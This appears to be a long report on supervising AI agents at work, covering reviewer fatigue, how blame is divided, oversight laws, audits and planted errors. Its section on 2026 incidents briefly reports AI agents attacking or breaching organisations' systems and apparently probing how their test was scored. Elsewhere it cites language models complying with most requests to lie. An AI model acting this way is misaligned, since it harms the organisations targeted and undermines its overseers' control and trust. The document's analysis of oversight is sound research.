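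Evidence from open-source software is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects at 224 organisations. The review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower than for others, but the gap disappeared after accounting for who had contributed them. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", a name that suggests people running many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review.

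### Long tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that a growing number of its researchers ran four or more coding agents at once, and that by mid-August agents did 3.1 workdays of activity for every workday of human labour. With eight-hour workdays, that is about 25 hours of agent activity per person per day. One agent running day and night would produce nearly that much, so the average doesn't mean that each researcher was watching three agents at a time. OpenAI's count of simultaneous agents also includes those that other agents started.

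Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier produced these figures, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The figures can't be used directly in the fan-out formula because four to eight hours is the estimated time for a person, not the agent's running time, and OpenAI doesn't say how long the interventions took.

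Between January and July, success rates generally rose and more researchers ran several agents at once. This suggests that skilled people can get good results while supervising several agents, at least in work they know well and can often test. It doesn't show how many mistakes the researchers overlooked, or how much of the improvement came from better agents.

### Reported mental fatigue

The main evidence on how supervising AI feels to workers is a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers about their use of AI, reported in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026) by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, most of them at Boston Consulting Group. Among those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced "brain fry", a kind of mental fatigue, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). People who used multiple tools or oversaw multiple agents were most at risk.

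According to Fortune (2026), workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Futurism's *Workers Are Cooked* names constant task switching as another main cause of this strain. An engineering manager in the survey article described switching between one tool that helped weigh technical decisions and another that wrote drafts, "double-checking every little thing".

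*AI Brain Fry*, an article based on an interview with one of the researchers, Gabriella Rosen Kellerman, says that brain fry increases major errors by 39% and raises the share of people who intend to quit from 25% to 34%. The survey can't establish that brain fry causes either effect. It relied on people's reports of errors rather than a count, and a badly run workplace could give people too many agents, tire them out and make them want to leave.

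According to the CHRO Association, using AI for routine tasks was associated with less burnout but not with less mental fatigue. The number of agents probably isn't the only cause of fatigue. ITPro reports that 26% of marketing workers had experienced "brain fry", compared with 18% in software engineering. Yet agents do far more work in software engineering than in any other field, according to Anthropic's data. Programmers may find supervision less tiring because they can run tests.

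## Who is held responsible when the system acted

Suppose a man with chest pain sends one of the urgent messages that the clinic's agent fails to escalate, and he has a heart attack that evening. His daughter asks what went wrong, and the receptionist tells her, "The system didn't pass it on."

This is true as an account of the cause, because the agent received the message and kept it. The manager could use the same words to deny having made a choice, although she approved the instruction to escalate only what was "probably urgent". The receptionist may mean that she had no power over the matter. If the threshold came with the software and the clinic could not change it, nobody working there that day had that power either.

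To find out which of these is right, the daughter would have to ask who could have changed the result, and when. The nurse couldn't have changed it that afternoon without opening the log, but the manager might have lowered the threshold a month earlier. *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that people may excuse harm by saying "the system decided", especially when the system presents itself as an authority or seems human.

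### Three accounts of where responsibility goes

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that sometimes nobody can justly be blamed. In his view, a person is responsible only if she has control, meaning that she knows the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. The manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is.

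A machine that keeps learning after it is sold doesn't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Nobody instructed the lift to do this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it because the lift had changed its own settings. A system that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors. Human supervision may not help, since the machine can have information its supervisor lacks or work too fast to follow.

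The clinic's agent may not learn on the job, but its behaviour is also hard to predict because it interprets an instruction in ordinary language. Still, if the manager knows that it misses about two urgent messages a day and keeps using it, she has accepted that rate, even if she doesn't know which messages it will miss. Matthias rejects statistics as an answer, because knowing that 97% of lifts work well doesn't rule out an error. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate matter. For most workplace agents it seems to be the central one, because somebody decided to use the agent and what to let it do.

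*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which people blame someone who had little control. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An Observer column on Memex lists examples including the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France aircraft and the safety driver of an Uber test car. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, notes that this can be accidental or intentional. At the clinic, an inquiry would probably start with the nurse, because she still has formal authority over the messages.

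In *The Unaccountability Machine*, Davies (2024) describes how organisations come to have nobody who can answer for a decision. He calls such arrangements accountability sinks. When an airline bumps a passenger from a flight, for example, the employee at the desk may have no power to reverse the decision, and whoever wrote the rule never meets the passenger. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes Davies's fundamental law of accountability, which is that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it.

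Taken literally, this law would let a manager escape responsibility by giving up her power. If she signs a contract for software with a fixed threshold, she can't change the threshold afterwards, but she should still be held responsible for signing it. The law works better if it also covers earlier decisions.

| Person | What they could change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | The threshold that comes with the product | Before the sale |
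| Clinic manager | The choice of software, the instruction, the nurse's other duties | Before and during use |
| Nurse | Whether she opens the log, if she has time | Each day |

An earlier decision can be hard to find. A Working Library describes a workplace where someone had declared, or only implied, that audience figures were all that mattered. Every later choice followed from that, and it was hard to say who had made any of them.

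Matthias asks whether blame would be fair, while Elish describes who gets blamed. Both could be right about the same accident if people blame the nurse and nobody deserves it. Matthias and Davies disagree more directly, because Matthias traces the problem to machines nobody can fully control, and Davies traces it to how people arrange an organisation. If the manager could have changed the threshold and had reason to, the clinic has no gap of the kind Matthias describes, even if it is hard to get anyone there to admit responsibility.

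### Letting another person or a die decide

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how much punishment people avoid by letting someone else make an unfair choice. Students in Zurich played in groups of four with 20 points to share. The first player could give everyone five points, or give nine each to himself and the second player and one each to the other two. He could also let the second player choose between these splits. Either the third or fourth player could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the others.

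In another version, the first player could delegate to a computerised die instead. Everyone knew the die would produce the unfair split 40% of the time.

| Version | Who chose the unfair split | Points taken from the first player | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation to a person | First player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Delegation to a person | Second player | 1.31 | 3.96 |
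| Delegation to a die | First player | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Delegation to a die | Die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person reduced the first player's punishment by 69%, and delegating to the die reduced it by 36%, even though the die had no intentions and nobody could punish it.

The participants seem to have understood this. Only 17% of first players delegated to the second player when punishment was impossible, compared with 56% when it was possible. In a ten-round version, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and the punishers did not become harsher towards them. First players who delegated also earned the most in the one-round game, averaging 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for those who chose the fair split and 4.73 for those who chose the unfair one.

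Bartling and Fischbacher propose that a player's responsibility depends on how much his move raised the probability of the unfair result. Their published measure relies on the punishers' beliefs about what others would do, but the choices people actually made allow a rough check. Of the first players, 17% chose the unfair split and 56% delegated to second players, who chose it 40% of the time, so the probability was about 39% before anyone moved. Delegation raised it to 40%, and the second player's unfair choice raised it to 100%. By this estimate, the second player was responsible for about 99% of the increase. But the first player received a quarter of the punishment the two shared, perhaps because he could have guaranteed a fair result and didn't.

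A workplace agent is like the die because punishing it is pointless, but it is also like the second player because it selects an option for a reason. The clinic's manager has more control than the first player, who couldn't choose the second player, give instructions or take the decision back. Observers might therefore leave more of the blame with her.

People who take an AI's advice but make the final decision themselves may be unable to shift much blame to the AI. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) compares people who followed selfish advice from a human with people who followed it from an AI. Observers rated responsibility on a scale where a higher score means more for the adviser and less for the decision-maker. The average was 37.8 when the adviser was human and 35.7 when it was an AI. Despite this small difference, observers did not punish the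 decision-maker detectably less for following the human.

### Setting a goal without naming the means

People may also behave worse when they don't have to state the unpleasant part of a task. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this question. In the first, 597 people saw ten die rolls and earned between one and six cents for each number reported, whether or not the report was true. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others instructed a simple program to report them.

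| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By telling the program what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate. The results among those who did were much the same, with more cheating the less they had to spell out. The figure for the dial needs some caution because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so someone who moved it a single notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. However, Köbis and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories.

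In the die-roll task, people who wrote instructions in ordinary language did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, people followed 42% of requests for complete dishonesty, while the language model GPT-4 followed 93%. In a game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, when a worker refuses to lie, the person who gave the instruction must either give up or lie themselves, and an agent that complies removes this obstacle.

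Delegating can also spare people from having to explain their decisions. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), participants did not have to write a justification for decisions they left to an AI, which gave them an incentive to delegate separate from any wish to avoid blame. They left at least 20% of decisions to it in every type of game, and more than half in one that involved trusting another player.

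#### How observers divide the blame

A vague instruction may make cheating easier and also reduce the blame placed on the person who gave it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked roughly 160 people to judge a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts to get money. Each person read one of three versions and rated the user's blame and the AI's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

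| What the user asked for | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Money, by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Money, with no method specified | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither; the AI chose the goal and the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The user received far less blame when the AI chose the method. Whether the user had asked for money made almost no further difference.

Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that a principal who sets only a goal may get dishonest results more easily and take less blame for them. But "make money" is an innocent request, whereas the only way to increase profit in the die-roll task was to misreport the rolls. Observers might be much harsher on someone who set that task's dial to "maximize profit", and Carro and Lagnado did not ask their participants to judge such a person.

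A further experiment reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. Participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. When another version of the story included the AI's developer, participants saw the developer as a major cause and judged the user, but not the AI, to be less of a cause.

### When the software can't be at fault in law

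In these surveys, people could blame the AI without anyone having to pay. A court can't hold an AI system liable, because under current law the system is not a legal person and can't pay compensation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines who is blamed when the AI can't be.

The researchers asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two stories each, such as one in which an AI system deletes a business's data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that provided it (the deployer). The researchers then explained that the AI could not bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the first round, 36% of the participants whose answers passed the attention checks blamed the AI in at least one story. One of them gave it 65% of the fault because "it deleted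 important business data without checking with anyone first".

Three participants began with the same division in a story about a leaked manuscript, but reassigned the AI's 15% differently.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave it all to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One kept the other shares in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
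| One moved fault away from the deployer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

These choices affect what the victim receives. Many US states reduce compensation by the victim's share of the fault, so on a loss of $100,000 the victim would get $90,000 in the first of these outcomes and $75,000 in the last. In a state that bars compensation for victims with any fault, the victim would get nothing in every outcome.

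Among cases where someone had blamed the AI, blame leaked to the victim or the user in 73% if the deployer should take all of the AI's share, and in 27% if everyone's share should grow in proportion. Nguyen and colleagues do not commit to either standard. The lower figure is better evidence for Elish's account because it counts only people who increased the victim's or user's blame by more than a proportional amount. It suggests that this shift is fairly common, though most participants didn't make it. Since everyone had to leave the AI out in the second round, the experiment also can't show how many people would have changed their answers just by thinking about the story again.

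### Air Canada answers for its chatbot

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia had to decide who was responsible for what a chatbot told a customer. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the website ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

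The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

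As far as the decision shows, no employee chose to give Moffatt the wrong answer, and perhaps nobody could have predicted it. Matthias might find a responsibility gap here, but the tribunal didn't need a person who had controlled that reply. Employers have long been held responsible for their staff in a similar way. Nguyen and colleagues explain that in US law an employer may have to take on all of an employee's share of the fault for a harm, and that courts could treat an AI system the same way. Courts could also treat it as a product. In the European Union, AI products released from 9 December 2026 come under strict liability, so the victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

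These rules determine who pays, but Matthias means more than that by responsibility. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. It also didn't determine who at Air Canada had put the chatbot into service or who was supposed to check its answers. A company can pay a few hundred dollars and still be an accountability sink for the next customer.

### Robodebt puts the burden on recipients

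Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used software to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the software spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year.

In an invented example, a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. The software would therefore record A$500 of undeclared income for every fortnight in which she received benefits.

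Before Robodebt, an official would usually have looked into such a mismatch and could have asked the employer for records. The scheme removed most of this checking and left recipients to prove that they didn't owe the money, sometimes with years-old payslips. The Federal Court of Australia found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

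The software did simple arithmetic and its mistakes were predictable, so Matthias's argument doesn't apply here. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way might be unlawful. People chose to use the method and to remove the checks. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel witnesses, traced those choices to particular ministers and senior officials.

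For recipients, though, the scheme worked much like one of Davies's sinks. Someone who telephoned about a debt reached an employee who couldn't change the method. Under Elish's account, an operator close to the decision would take the blame, but the scheme had often removed that person. The burden went to the recipient instead, much as some of Nguyen's mock jurors blamed the victim for the AI's fault.

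The government eventually repaid the money it had collected and settled a class action. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct. Identifying the people responsible took years and required an inquiry with powers that no individual recipient had.

### The Uber driver faces charges

In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

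The Board also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing the risks inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Some months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

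Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, and in 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was the only person charged. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Of the three cases, this one fits Elish's description best. Vasquez was the nearest human, and she was held responsible for a failure that engineers and managers had made more likely. But a person in a moral crumple zone can still have done something wrong, as Vasquez had, because watching the road was her job and she could have looked up and braked.

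The driver's fault also doesn't reduce Uber's. After decades of research on complacency, the company could expect that some driver would look away, even if it couldn't know who or when. Criminal law is poorly suited to this kind of failure because it usually focuses on one person's conduct, and different people made the decisions about crew size, software and training at different times.

### How companies explained incidents in 2026

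Companies have had to explain several incidents this year in which their agents did something nobody had asked for. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI attributed an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to a swarm of its own agents. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated independently and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their test was scored.

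Anthropic also named its models when it disclosed that they had breached three organisations. It added that the breaches had happened during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency (July 2026). In February, by contrast, Amazon denied that AI had caused an outage at its cloud business after the Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The company attributed the outage to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls.

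These explanations may all be accurate. In negligence cases, lawyers ask whether the harm would have happened but for a particular act. An incident involving an agent can easily have several causes that pass this test, such as the agent's choice of action, the access somebody gave it and the lack of a check. The facts don't determine which cause a company should put first, and putting any one first leaves a different question open.

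| What the company names | What it still has to explain |
|---|---|
| The model | Who set its task and gave it access |
| A misconfiguration | Who set up the system and who should have checked it |
| A partner | What the company checked before relying on the partner |
| A user | Why one person's mistake could do so much damage |

The choice of whom to blame also suggests a remedy. If the model is at fault, the company should retrain or restrict it, and if a user is at fault, the company may do no more than send staff on a course. Naming a partner can turn the matter into a dispute over a contract. The developer and the deployer of an AI system can agree how to share the risk, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, but the people the system harms took no part in that agreement.

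When a company says "the model did it," it admits that its own product was involved. The statement can be true about the cause and still leave out every decision that a person made. It may also draw attention away from the company's staff, since Carro and Lagnado's participants put most of the blame on the AI whenever it had chosen the method.

The companies' responses are some evidence of what they controlled. According to Axios (August 2026), OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations. Under Davies's law, both companies can be held accountable for whether such work goes ahead and under what conditions, even if nobody at either company chose the attacks.

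## Ways to keep decisions with people, and how well they work

Blame comes after the harm, so lawmakers have also tried to require a person to take part in decisions beforehand. Employers can use spending limits, random audits and planted errors. Some of these remedies, but not all, depend on the supervisor's attention, which tends to lapse.

### Laws that require a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if, for example, the person explicitly consents. It must then let them ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

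An organisation could avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by hiring someone to sign whatever the software produces. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines from 2018, under which a reviewer counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related problem in 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to applicants with poor scores. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at real authority instead of formal authority.

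By the same reasoning, an agent's urgency score might count as the decision if a clinic's staff nearly always follow it and the effect on the patient is serious enough. But the court set no percentage for "draws strongly", and a person who has been refused still has to find out about the score and challenge it.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

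These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It is therefore too early to know how well the duties work.

The list of abilities is sensible, but Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks include little about whether supervisors can realistically use these abilities at each decision. For example, the list includes awareness of automation bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented the bias. A supervisor could therefore satisfy this part of the law and still follow a bad recommendation.

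#### California's law on firing

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, is much narrower. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. Employers can't use an output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

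National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and reports that an employee is chronically absent. The reviewer opens the employee's file, sees that he is on protected leave and rejects the finding. The check works because the file contains information that the timecards don't. If she had only reread the timecards, she would have counted the same absences and agreed with the software. The law appears to allow that kind of review too.

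The law doesn't define "primarily", so an employer could claim that it merely consulted the system. Courts will probably have to settle how much reliance is too much. An employer that relied primarily on a system must tell the employee so in writing and name someone to contact. This notice can help even if the reviewer misses a mistake, because the employee has a strong reason to look for one and may know about evidence that the reviewer never saw.

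Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting to notification requirements for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). The new law does not cover hiring, promotion or independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). The state's labor commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce it (ITPro, *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*, 2026).

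SB 947 would protect the invented clinic's nurse from an automated dismissal, but it doesn't cover her patients' messages. AB 1979, another new California law, is more relevant to them. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that it bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. It is less clear whether an agent does this when it decides which messages a nurse will see than when it makes a diagnosis.

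### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and argues that such policies can do harm. He says people mostly can't do what the policies require, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and overriding it only when it is wrong. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and can blame that official when something goes wrong.

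Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the kind of oversight the agency proposes. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply is that oversight fails under particular conditions, which an organisation can change. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a supervisor needs enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. The clinic's nurse lacks access to the relevant facts for 390 messages a day, however conscientious she is. Mitchell and colleagues share much of Green's diagnosis, and even argue that supervising an agent wears down the abilities it requires, but they conclude that developers and employers should support supervisors better.

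These responses don't really defeat Green's argument, because a list of conditions is only useful if somebody checks that they hold. But they do show that he needn't conclude that we should give up on supervision. His demand for evidence seems right, and a clinic could meet it fairly easily. Before relying on its nurse to catch bad replies, it could measure how many she catches. Public review has a weakness too, since a busy committee could approve an agency's paperwork as readily as a busy official approves an algorithm's output.

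### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

A supervisor who has already seen the agent's answer may find it hard to form her own. One remedy is to make her record a decision first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two related designs in *To Trust or to Think*, where 199 people chose substitute ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in meals. Some made an initial choice before the AI's suggestion appeared, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away, but didn't eliminate the problem. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. Those who enjoy effortful thinking, and so may need the help least, benefited more than others.

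Later results are less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They didn't take longer, but they found the advice less useful, and when they disagreed with the AI they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer may simply make people stick to it, which helps or hurts depending on whether they are more accurate than the AI.

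Swaroop and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that time pressure changed which forms of assistance worked best in a set of logic puzzles. The best choice also depended on how inclined a person was to over-rely on the AI. A design that works when people have plenty of time might therefore not work at a busy reception desk.

The clinic's nurse could read each of the ten messages she receives a day in the patient's own words, and make her decision before seeing the agent's summary. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this also leaves a record, so the clinic could count how often she changed her mind after seeing the agent's view. But to decide first on the other 390, she would have to read them all, and the clinic would lose the time it saved by using the agent.

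### Planted errors

Airport screeners have long had to watch for threats that almost never appear. To address this, airports use threat image projection, in which software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun or knife into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener either flags it or learns that she missed it, so she gets practice and feedback, and her employer gets a measure of her performance.

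Laboratory work suggests why this could help. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects in simulated luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that people had become less willing to report a target, rather than less able to see one. Several attempts to correct this failed, but a short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback worked. People then remained more willing to report targets even when targets became rare again.

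Mitchell and colleagues propose doing the same with agents, and suggest that an employer respond to missed planted errors by giving the worker a break, a different task or retraining. In *Looks Fine to Me*, any benefit from seeing an agent visibly fail seemed to fade quickly, so employers would probably have to keep planting errors.

At the clinic, the software could insert a dangerous sentence into two of the 40 drafts the nurse reviews each day. It would have to automatically block those drafts from reaching patients, in case she missed one. The clinic would need roughly 100 planted errors, or 50 working days, to estimate her catch rate to within about ten percentage points. The test would also measure only how well she catches the kinds of mistakes someone thought to plant. A nurse who becomes very good at spotting wrong doses may be no better at noticing that a reply ignores half of the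 patient's question.

The clinic can also test the agent this way, by sending it 50 invented messages describing urgent symptoms. If these are as hard to recognize as real ones, an agent that misses half of the real urgent messages would miss about 25 of them, and the clinic would know within a day. The weakness is again the choice of examples, because staff may write "I have chest pain" when real patients write "feeling a bit odd since lunch".

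### Auditing the messages nobody escalated

Only real messages can reveal the kinds of mistake that nobody thought to test. As in the clinic's trial, though, a small sample of the 390 handled messages will often contain neither of the day's 2 urgent ones. If the nurse reads a random 20 each day and recognises every urgent message she reads, the chance that she sees neither is

(370/390) × (369/389) = 0.90,

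so she has a 10% chance of finding at least one. Over n days, the chance that she finds none is 0.90ⁿ. This falls to 10% after about 22 days, by which time she has read 440 messages.

| Messages read per day | Chance of finding a missed one that day | Days for a 90% chance | Messages read in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 22 | 440 |
| 40 | 19% | 11 | 440 |
| 195 | 75% | 2 | 390 |

The total hardly changes, so the main benefit of a larger daily sample is a faster result. Checking 20 messages a day at 30 seconds each takes ten minutes, which most clinics could manage. But the agent misses 44 urgent messages during those 22 days, and the nurse can expect to find two of them. The clinic can learn from the audit that it has a problem, but the audit will do almost nothing for the patients whose messages weren't sampled.

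A clean audit is also weak evidence that the agent misses few urgent messages. If the nurse finds no errors in 440 messages, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is 3 divided by 440, or 0.68%, by a common rule of thumb. At that rate, the agent could miss up to 2.7 urgent messages a day, which is more than it actually misses. To rule out more than one a day, she would need to read about 1,170 messages without finding a miss, which takes 59 days. If she recognises only 60% of the urgent messages she reads, the 22 days become 37.

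Random checking takes more work as the agent makes fewer errors. If the agent missed only one urgent message every ten days, the nurse would have to read about 9,000 messages for a 90% chance of finding a miss. At 20 a day, that would take roughly 450 days. By then the clinic would probably have changed the agent, so the early part of the sample would come from software it no longer used. Random checking therefore can't be the main safeguard against very rare errors.

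The clinic is more likely to find missed messages if it samples where errors are likely. If both missed messages were among the 100 that mention a symptom, a daily sample of 20 from those would have a 36% chance of including at least one, and six days of sampling would raise the chance to at least 90%. The clinic should still read a few of the other messages, because a targeted sample would miss urgent messages of a kind it didn't expect.

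### Measuring the agent before anyone corrects it

Even a careful employer can measure the wrong thing. Suppose a clinic tracks the share of replies that are correct when they reach patients, after the nurse has corrected them. The figures below are invented.

| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's drafts that are correct | 90% | 80% |
| Faulty drafts the nurse corrects | 70% | 85% |
| Replies that are correct when sent | 97% | 97% |

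The agent makes twice as many mistakes in autumn, but the nurse works harder and the share of correct replies after review stays at 97%. If the manager takes that figure as proof that the agent no longer needs a reviewer, the share of faulty replies will rise from 3% to 20%.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. If s is the agent's own success rate and c is the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, the success rate after full review is

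s + (1 − s)c.

In his example, an agent that succeeds 66.7% of the time appears to succeed 90% of the time when a reviewer catches 70% of its errors. He concludes that an agent's authority should depend only on s, its success rate before review. The final rate is still useful because it describes what patients receive, but it measures the agent and the nurse together.

Counting the nurse's corrections isn't quite enough to find s, because she misses some faulty drafts. In autumn she corrects 17 of every 100 drafts and misses three faulty ones, so counting only her corrections would put the agent's accuracy at 83% instead of 80%. This overestimate grows as she becomes less careful. Someone else has to grade a sample of the original drafts, preferably without seeing her corrections.

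Azevedo's formula also shows when an agent is too weak for review to bring its work up to the target. Suppose the clinic needs 80% of the work to be correct, the agent gets 55% right alone, and the reviewer catches 65% of errors. Reviewing everything would add 29.25 percentage points, and the clinic needs 25, so the reviewer has to check about 85% of the work. If the agent got only 40% right, reviewing everything at the same catch rate would bring the total to 79%, just short of the target.

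These results come from a simple model. Azevedo tested it in simulations and a partly reconstructed workflow, but not with working supervisors. The model uses a fixed catch rate for the reviewer, whereas real reviewers tire. But the argument for keeping the two rates separate requires little more than arithmetic.

Mitchell and colleagues describe how training could build masking into the agent itself. Developers often train agents on people's approvals. If a tired supervisor approves anything that reads smoothly, training may reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next supervisor less careful. They present this as a possible feedback loop and haven't shown it happening.

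### Limits on what the agent can do

A spending limit, like an email account that can't delete messages, doesn't depend on anyone's attention or on how the agent interprets its instructions. But if a clinic's payment software only rejects orders above $500, an agent that places 80 orders a day could still spend $40,000 a day, so the clinic also needs a daily limit.

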